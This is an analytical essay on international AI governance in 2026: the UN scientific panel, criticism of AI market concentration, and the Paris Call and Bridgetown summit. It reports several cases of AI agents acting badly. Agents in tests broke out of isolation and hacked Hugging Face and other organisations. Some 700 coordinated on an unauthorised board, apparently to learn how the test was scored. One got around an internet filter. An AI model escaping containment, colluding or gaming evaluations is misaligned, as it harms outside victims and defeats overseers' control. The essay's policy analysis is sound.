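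The schedule seems to have harmed the report more than the balance did. The members covered seven broad domains in about 35 pages, and some of the text shows signs of haste. In the summary they write that over 60 per cent of jobs in 2018 were new compared with 1945, without naming a country. In the body they give roughly 60 per cent, for the United States, compared with 1940. They also describe their agreement as "broad, but not unilateral", probably meaning "unanimous". A longer outside review would have caught these small slips, and governments that dislike the findings will look for larger ones.

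A six-year cycle would be too slow for a technology that changes every few months. The panel could keep its pace and still publish its members' interests, its working rules and any dissent on the most serious claims. Publishing these would make the science harder to dismiss without giving governments more control over it.

### Development and dependence

The researcher Bradley McNeil makes a different criticism in *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration, But UN's Vision Entrenches It* (2026). He credits the panel with addressing concentration more directly than earlier UN documents did, but argues that it also encourages countries to adopt AI quickly, which requires investment from the companies that already dominate the industry. A country might build its own data centre and still depend on Nvidia's chips, Amazon's cloud services and OpenAI's models. He thinks the UN treats exclusion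 from the AI economy as the problem when it should also question who controls that economy.

McNeil adds that the Advisory Body warned about concentration in 2023 but that the Compact largely left the warning out. States also left market power out of the 2025 resolution's seven subjects for the Dialogue, which include safety, human rights and open-source software.

The panel's defenders could reply that its mandate does not allow it to prescribe policy, but this is only partly a defence because the members do suggest remedies. They write that a Global Fund on AI, proposed by Guterres, "may help" countries that cannot afford to develop AI alone. McNeil objects that such a fund could deepen dependence if large companies supplied the computing power, models and training. He accepts that the UN cannot pass binding resolutions to take control away from those companies.

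A stronger reply is that staying out does not free a country from dependence either. The panel cites a programme in India that has used AI to screen more than 600,000 people for an eye disease caused by diabetes, with clinics that could treat them. Refusing such a tool would do little to reduce the largest developers' market share, and patients would lose their sight. The panel also discusses models that anyone can download. A supplier cannot later withdraw such a model, and sensitive data can stay in the country. But users can remove a downloaded model's safeguards, so reducing dependence on companies may also weaken protection against misuse.

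McNeil is right that wider adoption and less concentration are separate goals, and that the UN tends to write as if progress on the first were progress on the second. Whether the goals conflict will depend largely on how the fund spends any money it receives. Credits for the big cloud services would bring more customers to companies that already dominate the market. Shared regional computing centres, local engineers and open models would give countries capacity they could keep using if a supplier or its government cut them off.

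## AI agent incidents and the push for common safety rules, July to December 2026

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data online, disclosed that attackers had broken into its systems. Four days later OpenAI found that the attackers were probably its own AI agents, which it had been running through a cybersecurity test. Campaigners for AI rules had never before had such an event to cite. By late November, 32 states had signed a call for mandatory testing of the most advanced models, and the UN Secretary-General wanted a common framework for AI risk within a year. But the calls that governments signed are not legally binding, and neither the United States nor China was among the first signatories.

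### Who brought the incidents to light

The attack on Hugging Face lasted from 11 to 13 July. According to Fortune, OpenAI published a report on it on 26 August, alongside separate reports by two AI safety non-profits, METR and Redwood Research. METR found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack, apparently to find out how the test was scored.

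On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests dating back to April, Anadolu Agency reported. It disclosed a fourth incident in September. Later that month OpenAI announced that its agents had probed US government websites, and it paused training of its latest models, according to the Associated Press.

Companies, not governments, made all of these incidents public. The public would have heard about the Hugging Face breach even if OpenAI had kept quiet, because Hugging Face was the victim. Developers disclosed the other cases themselves, and Anthropic did so about three months after the earliest of its breaches. METR and Redwood could hardly have studied the agents' messages without OpenAI's records.

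In September, Republican senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry into the Hugging Face breach. The US Federal Trade Commission is also investigating AI developers, but Axios reported that that investigation began before OpenAI disclosed its part in the breach.

*A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), a statement from the President of Finland drawn up with Norway, covers the incidents in only one sentence, which says that AI systems had recently been "circumventing testing safeguards, exploiting vulnerabilities and gaining unauthorized access to real-world systems". The statement names no company, which probably made signing easier for leaders whose governments want AI companies to invest.

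The incidents gave advocates examples with a short chain from cause to harm. Before July, they had to ask officials to imagine an AI system acting against its developer's wishes and harming outsiders, but afterwards they could cite cases that the developers had confirmed. However, the harm was damage to organisations' computer systems, which is very different from a landmine injuring a child.

### The responses of September

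Several kinds of response followed within a few weeks, and they differ greatly in how far they commit anyone.

| Date in 2026 | Event | What it commits anyone to |
|---|---|---|
| 7 September | Volker Türk, the UN's human rights chief, calls for red lines | Nothing |
| 12 September | Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, calls for slower AI development | Anthropic, then OpenAI, promise to admit outside evaluators |
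| 21 September | Norway and Finland publish their call for control of frontier models | Political support from the leaders who sign |
| 23 September | Amodei and Sam Altman of OpenAI brief the UN Security Council | Nothing |
| 25 September | The United States announces an AI incident channel with China | The two governments agree to talk |
| 29 September | Six companies sign a White House accord | Voluntary promises on internal controls and auditors |
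| 9 November | Governments and companies sign the Paris Call | Voluntary promises on testing, incidents and shutdown |
| 23 November | The UN and Barbados hold the Bridgetown summit | Nothing; the hosts issue an appeal |

Türk used the same term as the red lines campaign, which had announced its appeal at the UN a year earlier. His support shows that the term had reached the top of the UN, but a human rights chief cannot bind governments. Some of the pressure came from inside the industry. AI employees published a letter on pacing development, and Amodei made a similar argument in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating globally. Altman and Elon Musk said they agreed.

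Norway and Finland proposed an international body to oversee AI development. Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, said concerns expressed by AI companies had prompted the initiative, according to News' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). He compared the proposed body to the International Atomic Energy Agency.

The statement contains three requests. Companies should adopt safety protocols that include "mandatory pre-deployment testing and independent evaluation", and give evaluators enough access to judge the risks. Governments should coordinate their standards and share reports of serious incidents. UN members should explore creating an institution to "set standards, enable verification, and convene states when capability thresholds are crossed".

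This is stronger than anything in the Bletchley Declaration, and it revives the idea of thresholds, which ministers had dropped after Seoul. But the leaders set no thresholds themselves. They also asked companies for mandatory testing, although governments are normally the ones who make tests mandatory. Any signatory could propose a testing law at home without waiting for the UN.

Twenty-two leaders signed at first, representing 20 countries and the European Commission, including Germany, Canada, Kenya, Singapore and South Africa. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) notes that Britain, France, the United States and China were not among them. Guterres welcomed the idea of an institution in almost the same words as the leaders. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's technology envoy, said 32 states had signed by the Bridgetown summit, according to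 HeadTopics' *UN Secretary-General to Host AI Safety Summit in Barbados*.

The campaign group AlgorithmWatch thought the leaders were asking for the wrong thing. Its director, Matthias Spielkamp, said that governments were losing control of companies, not of a technology, according to cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*. He argued that a world agreement would take years, while the EU and the United States could already enforce European rules and laws against hacking. He wanted prison sentences for executives or fines in the billions. His proposal would be quicker for incidents that break existing laws, but it would do less about a dangerous ability that testers might find before anybody had been harmed.

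On 22 September, Trump told the General Assembly that the United States rejected any attempt to "construct a globalist scheme" to control AI (Karadeglija, 2026, *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI*). Altman and Amodei briefed the Security Council the next day, and Bengio was also due to speak. Briefings can raise a subject's standing, but they do not impose new duties on Council members.

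The US government preferred arrangements it could control. On 25 September it announced a channel for AI incidents and a regular dialogue with China, according to Axios. This may be more useful in an emergency than a declaration by 32 other states, because most of the leading developers are in the US and China. But the channel gives no role to other countries where an AI system might do damage.

In the accord of 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI agreed with Trump on internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord has no legal force, though Trump called it "morally binding". The Brussels Times describes it as "focused mainly on self-regulation".

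### The Paris Call

On 9 November President Macron brought together about 50 people in Paris and online. According to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026), they included Altman, Amodei, Bengio, the US Treasury secretary and the leaders of eight countries, among them Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone. The meeting ended with the signing of the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which some reports shorten to the Paris Call for AI Security.

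Haber's *Yapay zeka güvenliği için ülkeler ve teknoloji devleri güçlerini birleştirdi* (2026) gives the first signatories, as announced by the Canadian prime minister's office:

- **Governments:** Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway
- **Companies:** Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, Sakana AI and Synthesia
- **Civil society:** AI Safety Connect, Ifri, LawZero and SaferAI

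Britain took part in the meeting but is not on this list. Neither is Japan, although Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?* names it as an early endorser. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* notes that Google and Meta did not sign. Nvidia and xAI are also missing from the Paris list. All four companies had made voluntary promises to their own government by joining the White House accord six weeks earlier, but had not, or not yet, made promises to a group of foreign governments.

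The signatories promised to build a common framework for evaluating advanced models, using the work of the existing network of government testing institutes. The evaluations would focus on cyberattacks, on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and on loss of control. The signatories would publish non-sensitive results in a standard format and collect them in a public repository. They also promised better early warnings and reports of serious incidents.

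The developers promised to publish what they know about their models' abilities, limits and risks, to help qualified independent experts evaluate them, and to have ways of interrupting the models. Governments promised confidential channels for whistle-blowers and clearer rules on who is responsible for large-scale damage, including across borders. Those rules are meant to protect victims and give companies legal certainty.

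The French presidency presented the Call as the first declaration to combine company commitments in support of a coordinated international response, although sixteen companies had made more specific promises in Seoul in 2024. The Paris text was newer in that leading frontier developers signed it alongside heads of government. Their participation may also have weakened it. In September, political leaders acting without companies had asked for mandatory testing before release. In the Call, according to ABC Color, developers agree to "facilitate" evaluation by experts, which leaves open who chooses the experts and whether they see a model before the public does.

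The public repository could be the most valuable part. The UN's scientific panel had warned in July that governments depend on what developers choose to show them, and results in a common format would let outsiders compare companies. The repository's value will depend on who decides which results are too sensitive to publish, because governments most need to see results showing that a model can help make a weapon, and developers have the best reason to withhold those.

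Florian Martin-Bariteau, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, told Global News that he did not object to the text but that it would never work without regulators to follow it up. The French announcement specified neither a timetable nor sanctions, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026). Some doubt is justified because Mistral missed the deadline it had accepted in Seoul.

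Some signatories are also business partners. Canada signed the Call alongside Cohere and LawZero, the non-profit that Bengio founded. The Canadian government is investing $1.6 billion in Cohere, and Karadeglija reports that it is putting another $150 million into Bengio's work on safer AI. A government that owns part of a developer has a financial reason to keep the rules light, though this does not make the signatories' promises insincere.

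### The Bridgetown summit

Two weeks later, on Monday 23 November, António Guterres and Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, opened the Bridgetown Special Summit on AI Safety. Gill told Goldberg, in *A Summit in Barbados Offers an Opportunity for Global Cooperation*, that the summit was a response to rising concern about AI models that had hacked into websites and acted against the goals people had given them. He said 135 countries had mentioned AI at the General Assembly in September, up from close to 50 in 2025 and three in 2017.

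His figures show how quickly attention grew, but they are weaker evidence of what governments wanted. HeadTopics reports that 135 leaders "raised concerns" about AI, whereas Gill told Goldberg that the countries had mentioned it, "including its risks". Those mentions would presumably include Trump's speech against a global scheme.

Gill also had an older reason to want the summit, which was that many countries could not respond to an incident if one reached them. He cited World Bank data showing that high-income countries have about 500 incident response teams and low-income countries have six. He also stressed that ordinary systems, not only frontier models, can do harm wherever people use them without safeguards or local knowledge.

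The organisers planned no negotiated outcome and left out military uses of AI. HeadTopics said the organisers expected about 150 people in person and online, including ministers from Norway and Finland, heads of safety institutes, members of the scientific panel, a senior American diplomat and Chinese experts. Berliner Zeitung's *„Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit“* puts the size of the meeting at more than 250. An American diplomat's attendance is a reason not to say the United States was boycotting the process, but it does not indicate support for the result.

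#### What Guterres proposed

Guterres asked for a multilateral framework for managing AI risks. Noroeste's *Guterres advierte que la IA traerá un cambio histórico de poder* has the fullest list of its elements:

- shared safety measures
- common approaches to testing
- clear safeguards and standards
- basic transparency requirements
- independent evaluation and oversight of advanced models
- help for every country to put these into practice

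Governments would also report serious incidents across borders, according to Berliner Zeitung. Gill said beforehand that the framework would be a structure on which countries could build their own safety systems, not a treaty or a regulation. In his opening speech, Guterres similarly said he wanted comparable assessments and common terms without assuming that one model suits every country, according to the Emirati news agency WAM (2026).

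This design has a political advantage because a government can support it without handing any power to the UN. But "independent oversight" means little unless somebody has the right to see a company's models. The proposal does not specify who would provide the oversight or what would happen if a developer refused access.

The timetable is less clear than most headlines suggested. Arab News' *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* quotes Guterres asking states to "develop within the next year a globally inclusive and principles-based multilateral framework". But dpa-AFX reports that at the closing press conference he announced a call from Bridgetown for states to "begin discussions" on one, which governments could satisfy by holding a meeting, without completing a framework within the year.

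Neither is a commitment by states. Berliner Zeitung describes the summit's final statement as a political appeal by the two hosts that contains no firm funding pledges, and says it is unclear which governments will formally join. Guterres had hoped for about $3 billion in initial pledges to a global fund for AI capacity, but the statement names no donors.

#### What Mottley wanted

Mottley had already pressed for changes to global rules as the leader of a small country. In 2022 she launched the Bridgetown Initiative, which seeks reforms to international lending. At the AI summit she complained that small states often have no say over rules that affect them. She said only governments willing to regulate and legislate could rein in the concentration of power.

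She was more specific than Guterres about companies' responsibilities. She agreed, when asked, that an AI laboratory should pay if one of its agents hacked a bank in Barbados, and that her government should have an "off button" to cut access to the laboratory's models in an emergency. She thought the off button should be a condition of sale.

The two answers deal with different dangers. An off button would help if a model that Barbados had bought malfunctioned. It would not stop an agent running in California, so the bank would still need a way to claim damages from a foreign company. The Paris Call promises to clarify responsibility for damage across borders, but it does not specify who should pay. Barbados has fewer than 300,000 people, which gives it little bargaining power with a large supplier. If the Caribbean countries bought AI systems together on the same terms, a company would find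 it harder to refuse.

Mottley also wanted investment in local infrastructure, data and training so that AI would reflect local priorities, according to TechCentral.ie's *UN chief Guterres calls for global framework to manage risks*. Vukosi Marivate, a member of the scientific panel, said that models work worse in many African languages and Caribbean creoles and may also be less safe in them, according to UA.News' *Guterres calls for global AI safety rules*.

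#### Microsoft's message and Macron's condition

Brad Smith, the president of Microsoft, said in a video message that AI was in some ways "moving faster than the speed of safety". He added that AI needed to spread faster, especially in poorer countries. The two statements are compatible, since a company could slow the release of its most powerful model while selling older ones more widely. But both suit a company that sells AI services and would prefer rules on new models to limits on sales.

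Macron, also by video, said that 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had now signed the Paris Call, one more of each than Gill had counted. He argued that companies should have to agree to its principles before they can sell in a market. This was the boldest idea of the day, because it would turn a voluntary text into a condition of doing business. Trade restrictions served a similar purpose in the Montreal Protocol, and the European Union is large enough to try it. Signing is easy, however, so the condition would achieve little unless the EU also checked whether companies followed the principles.

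Guterres took the proposal to the Security Council the next day, in an open debate on resolving conflicts in a time of rapid technological change. Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reports that he asked for "common baselines for frontier AI systems" and said the companies that build them must be held accountable. He compared AI with aviation, medicine and nuclear energy, which people trust because governments hold the makers to account. He also repeated his call for a treaty on autonomous weapons, three days after governments in Geneva had put off a decision on one. In Xinhua's account, he now spoke of "working toward" a risk framework and mentioned no deadline.

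### Proposals that were waiting for a crisis

Most of the proposals that governments took up are older than the incidents, as we would expect if the incidents opened a policy window in Kingdon's sense. Researchers recommended shared records of AI incidents in 2020. Guterres named the International Atomic Energy Agency as a possible model in 2023, and the red lines campaign proposed a similar inspection body in 2025.

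Some of Guterres's wording also predated the breach by days. At the Global Dialogue in Geneva on 6 and 7 July, he said that if countries agreed on how to test systems, measure risk and assign responsibility, "safety travels with the technology", according to UNRIC's *From AI to 'killer robots'* (2026). In Bridgetown he told delegates that "safety must travel with the technology", according to Radio Generation's *UN chief warns AI development is outpacing safety regulations*.

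Companies had also asked for international action before July. In June, at the G7 summit in France, Altman said that countries needed an "international forum" to draw up limits on AI, according to SecurityWeek's *French President Urges US to Share Cutting-Edge AI*. Macron urged democracies to cooperate on regulation. The Next Web's *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition* lists many of the executives who attended. Eight of the ten companies that first signed the Paris Call were represented at the summit, so France had assembled most of its coalition before the attack on Hugging Face.

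The incidents therefore explain the timing of the push for common rules better than its content. Without them, Norway and Finland would have had a weaker case for a joint statement in September, and Guterres might not have held a special summit in the last weeks of his term. They probably had the most effect on the demand for incident reporting, which appears in the Norwegian-Finnish call, the Paris Call and the Bridgetown proposal.

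The political conditions were only partly in place. Many governments wanted to act, and leading developers were asking for rules, but the American president had ruled out a global scheme and Beijing had not publicly promised support. In Finnemore and Sikkink's terms, the norm of outside testing gained supporters but not the critical states. These conditions were enough for voluntary texts, which governments had also agreed at Bletchley without an incident to prompt them.

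### Company leaders as advocates

In 2023 scientists and campaigners did most of the persuading, and company leaders added their signatures. By 2026 these leaders had become norm entrepreneurs themselves. Støre said that their worries had moved him to act. Guterres used their warnings as evidence, arguing in Bridgetown that when the developers themselves say the risks could be profound, the world has a responsibility to listen.

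That argument is reasonable, because Amodei and Altman know what their models did in tests that no outsider has seen, and chief executives rarely ask governments to restrict their own products. OpenAI also took a risk by pausing training, since a developer that stops work for a few weeks may fall behind. Companies that wanted only good publicity could have chosen something less risky.

Large AI developers may still shape the rules in their own favour, and the proposals give them several ways to do so. In June, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had asked for a coalition led by the United States, where both have the most influence. If companies coordinate the pace of progress, as Amodei suggested, the current leaders could preserve their advantage. Competition law usually forbids rivals from agreeing on how fast to release new products. Large developers can also afford to host evaluators more easily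 than start-ups can.

Talk of a danger to all of humanity can also distract from a company's own mistakes. OpenAI's agents broke into another company, and Anthropic blamed its breaches partly on badly configured tests. In Spielkamp's view, companies should answer for these failures under existing law. A leader who says the whole world must cooperate may be right about the long-term problem but still draw attention away from these failures.

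The companies' motives are hard to know, so governments would do better to judge them by the terms they accept. A developer gives something up when it accepts evaluators chosen by somebody else, publishes unflattering results and agrees to pay for damage. The promises made by November do not go that far. Amodei and Altman offered to admit outside evaluators, and the Paris Call commits companies to cooperate with qualified experts, but neither the offers nor the Call gives a regulator the final say over who is chosen.

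Employees could check their employers' claims, because they also see the internal tests and do not always share the company's view of them. The whistle-blower channels in the Paris Call could therefore matter a great deal, provided governments set them up and protect the people who use them.

### The case against slowing down

AI industry leaders disagree about whether to slow development. The heads of Nvidia and Meta, Jensen Huang and Mark Zuckerberg, want it to continue at full speed, according to HeadTopics' *UN chief Guterres calls for global AI risk management framework*. Nvidia sells the chips that developers train their models on, so a slowdown would reduce its sales. Elon Musk, who supports a slowdown, also has a commercial interest because he has his own AI company.

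Opponents of a slowdown have serious arguments. A slower pace would delay AI's benefits as well as its dangers, and after the Paris meeting the British government pointed to AI's potential in treating cancer and dementia. Governments cannot easily verify that every developer has slowed down, so a pause might help whichever company or country ignored it. One possible middle course is for companies to delay individual models. Zuckerberg said in September that Meta had delayed a model over safety and security concerns, ETV Bharat reported, and he implied that the industry as a whole did not need to slow down.

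The incidents can support this view. The best-known breaches happened during tests, some of them badly set up, so the obvious remedy is better containment. But OpenAI had tightened its controls after July and still had another escape. On 20 September, according to the Press Trust of India, an agent in a training run got around a filter on internet access and sent questions to an outside chatbot. If developers cannot yet reliably contain the models they have, there is a good case for waiting before they build stronger ones. None of the international texts of 2026 specifies how long to wait.

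Governments that accept the need for safety rules also differ on method. Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, supported more exchanges on risk assessment after the Paris meeting but stressed that states could take different approaches to monitoring models. Her position is compatible with the framework Guterres proposed, but much less so with Støre's international institution.

### After Guterres

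Guterres leaves office on 31 December 2026, eleven months before his one-year deadline would expire. He said he would advise his successor to give particular attention to keeping AI under control, according to Mediafax's *Omenirea trebuie să păstreze controlul asupra propriei lumi*.

In early December nobody could say who the next UN secretary-general would be. The Security Council has to recommend a candidate, who needs at least nine of its 15 votes and no veto from a permanent member. Ten secret straw polls had failed to produce such a candidate by 30 November. Business Standard's *UN still hasn't agreed on next secretary-general as Dec 31 deadline nears* gives the results of the tenth poll for the four leading candidates.

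| Candidate | For | Against | Permanent members against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rebeca Grynspan, Costa Rica | 11 | 4 | 2 |
| Lana Nusseibeh, United Arab Emirates | 8 | 5 | 1 |
| Carolyn Rodrigues Birkett, Guyana | 8 | 5 | 2 |
| Rafael Grossi, Argentina | 7 | 8 | 3 |

There is therefore no successor whose position on the framework can be reported, and the candidates' backgrounds are a poor guide to their views. Grossi runs the nuclear energy agency that Støre wants to imitate, and Nusseibeh's government signed the Norwegian-Finnish call, but neither fact commits the candidate to a position. Candidates who need to avoid an American veto also have a reason to say little about global control of AI.

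The UN Charter does not say what should happen if the secretary-general's post is empty. The Council might name an acting chief, or the General Assembly might extend Guterres's term, according to The Straits Times' *UN could soon be leaderless as race to succeed Guterres stalls*. An extension would keep the proposal's sponsor in office for a while, whereas a caretaker would probably avoid a dispute with Washington over AI, especially while the UN is dealing with American funding cuts. If the deadlock lasts into January, the Council choosing the next secretary-general will have five new members, including Austria, which led the General Assembly's resolutions on autonomous weapons. UA.News' *The UN Security Council Has Not Agreed on a Successor to Guterres* (2026) lists the changes, which do not affect the permanent members or their vetoes.

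A secretary-general cannot adopt a framework, so his departure does not end the proposal. His office matters because it can convene governments, assign staff to write papers and keep a subject on the agenda between meetings. Gill's technology office is permanent, but he may not stay to run it because new secretaries-general usually choose their own senior team. The proposal could most naturally continue at the second Global Dialogue in May 2027, where states already have to agree on common understandings about AI governance. One of the Dialogue's two chairs is the ambassador of Saint Kitts and Nevis, a Caribbean neighbour of Barbados.

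National governments could also take over the push for common safety rules. Norway will make frontier AI safety its priority when it chairs Nordic and Baltic cooperation on digital policy in 2027, according to Nordic Defence Sector's *Norway to put frontier AI safety first as Nordic digital chair* (2026). Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants to make AI a leading issue of his country's G20 presidency that year. The G20 would bring the United States and China into the discussion but leave out Barbados and most of the other small states Mottley was speaking for.
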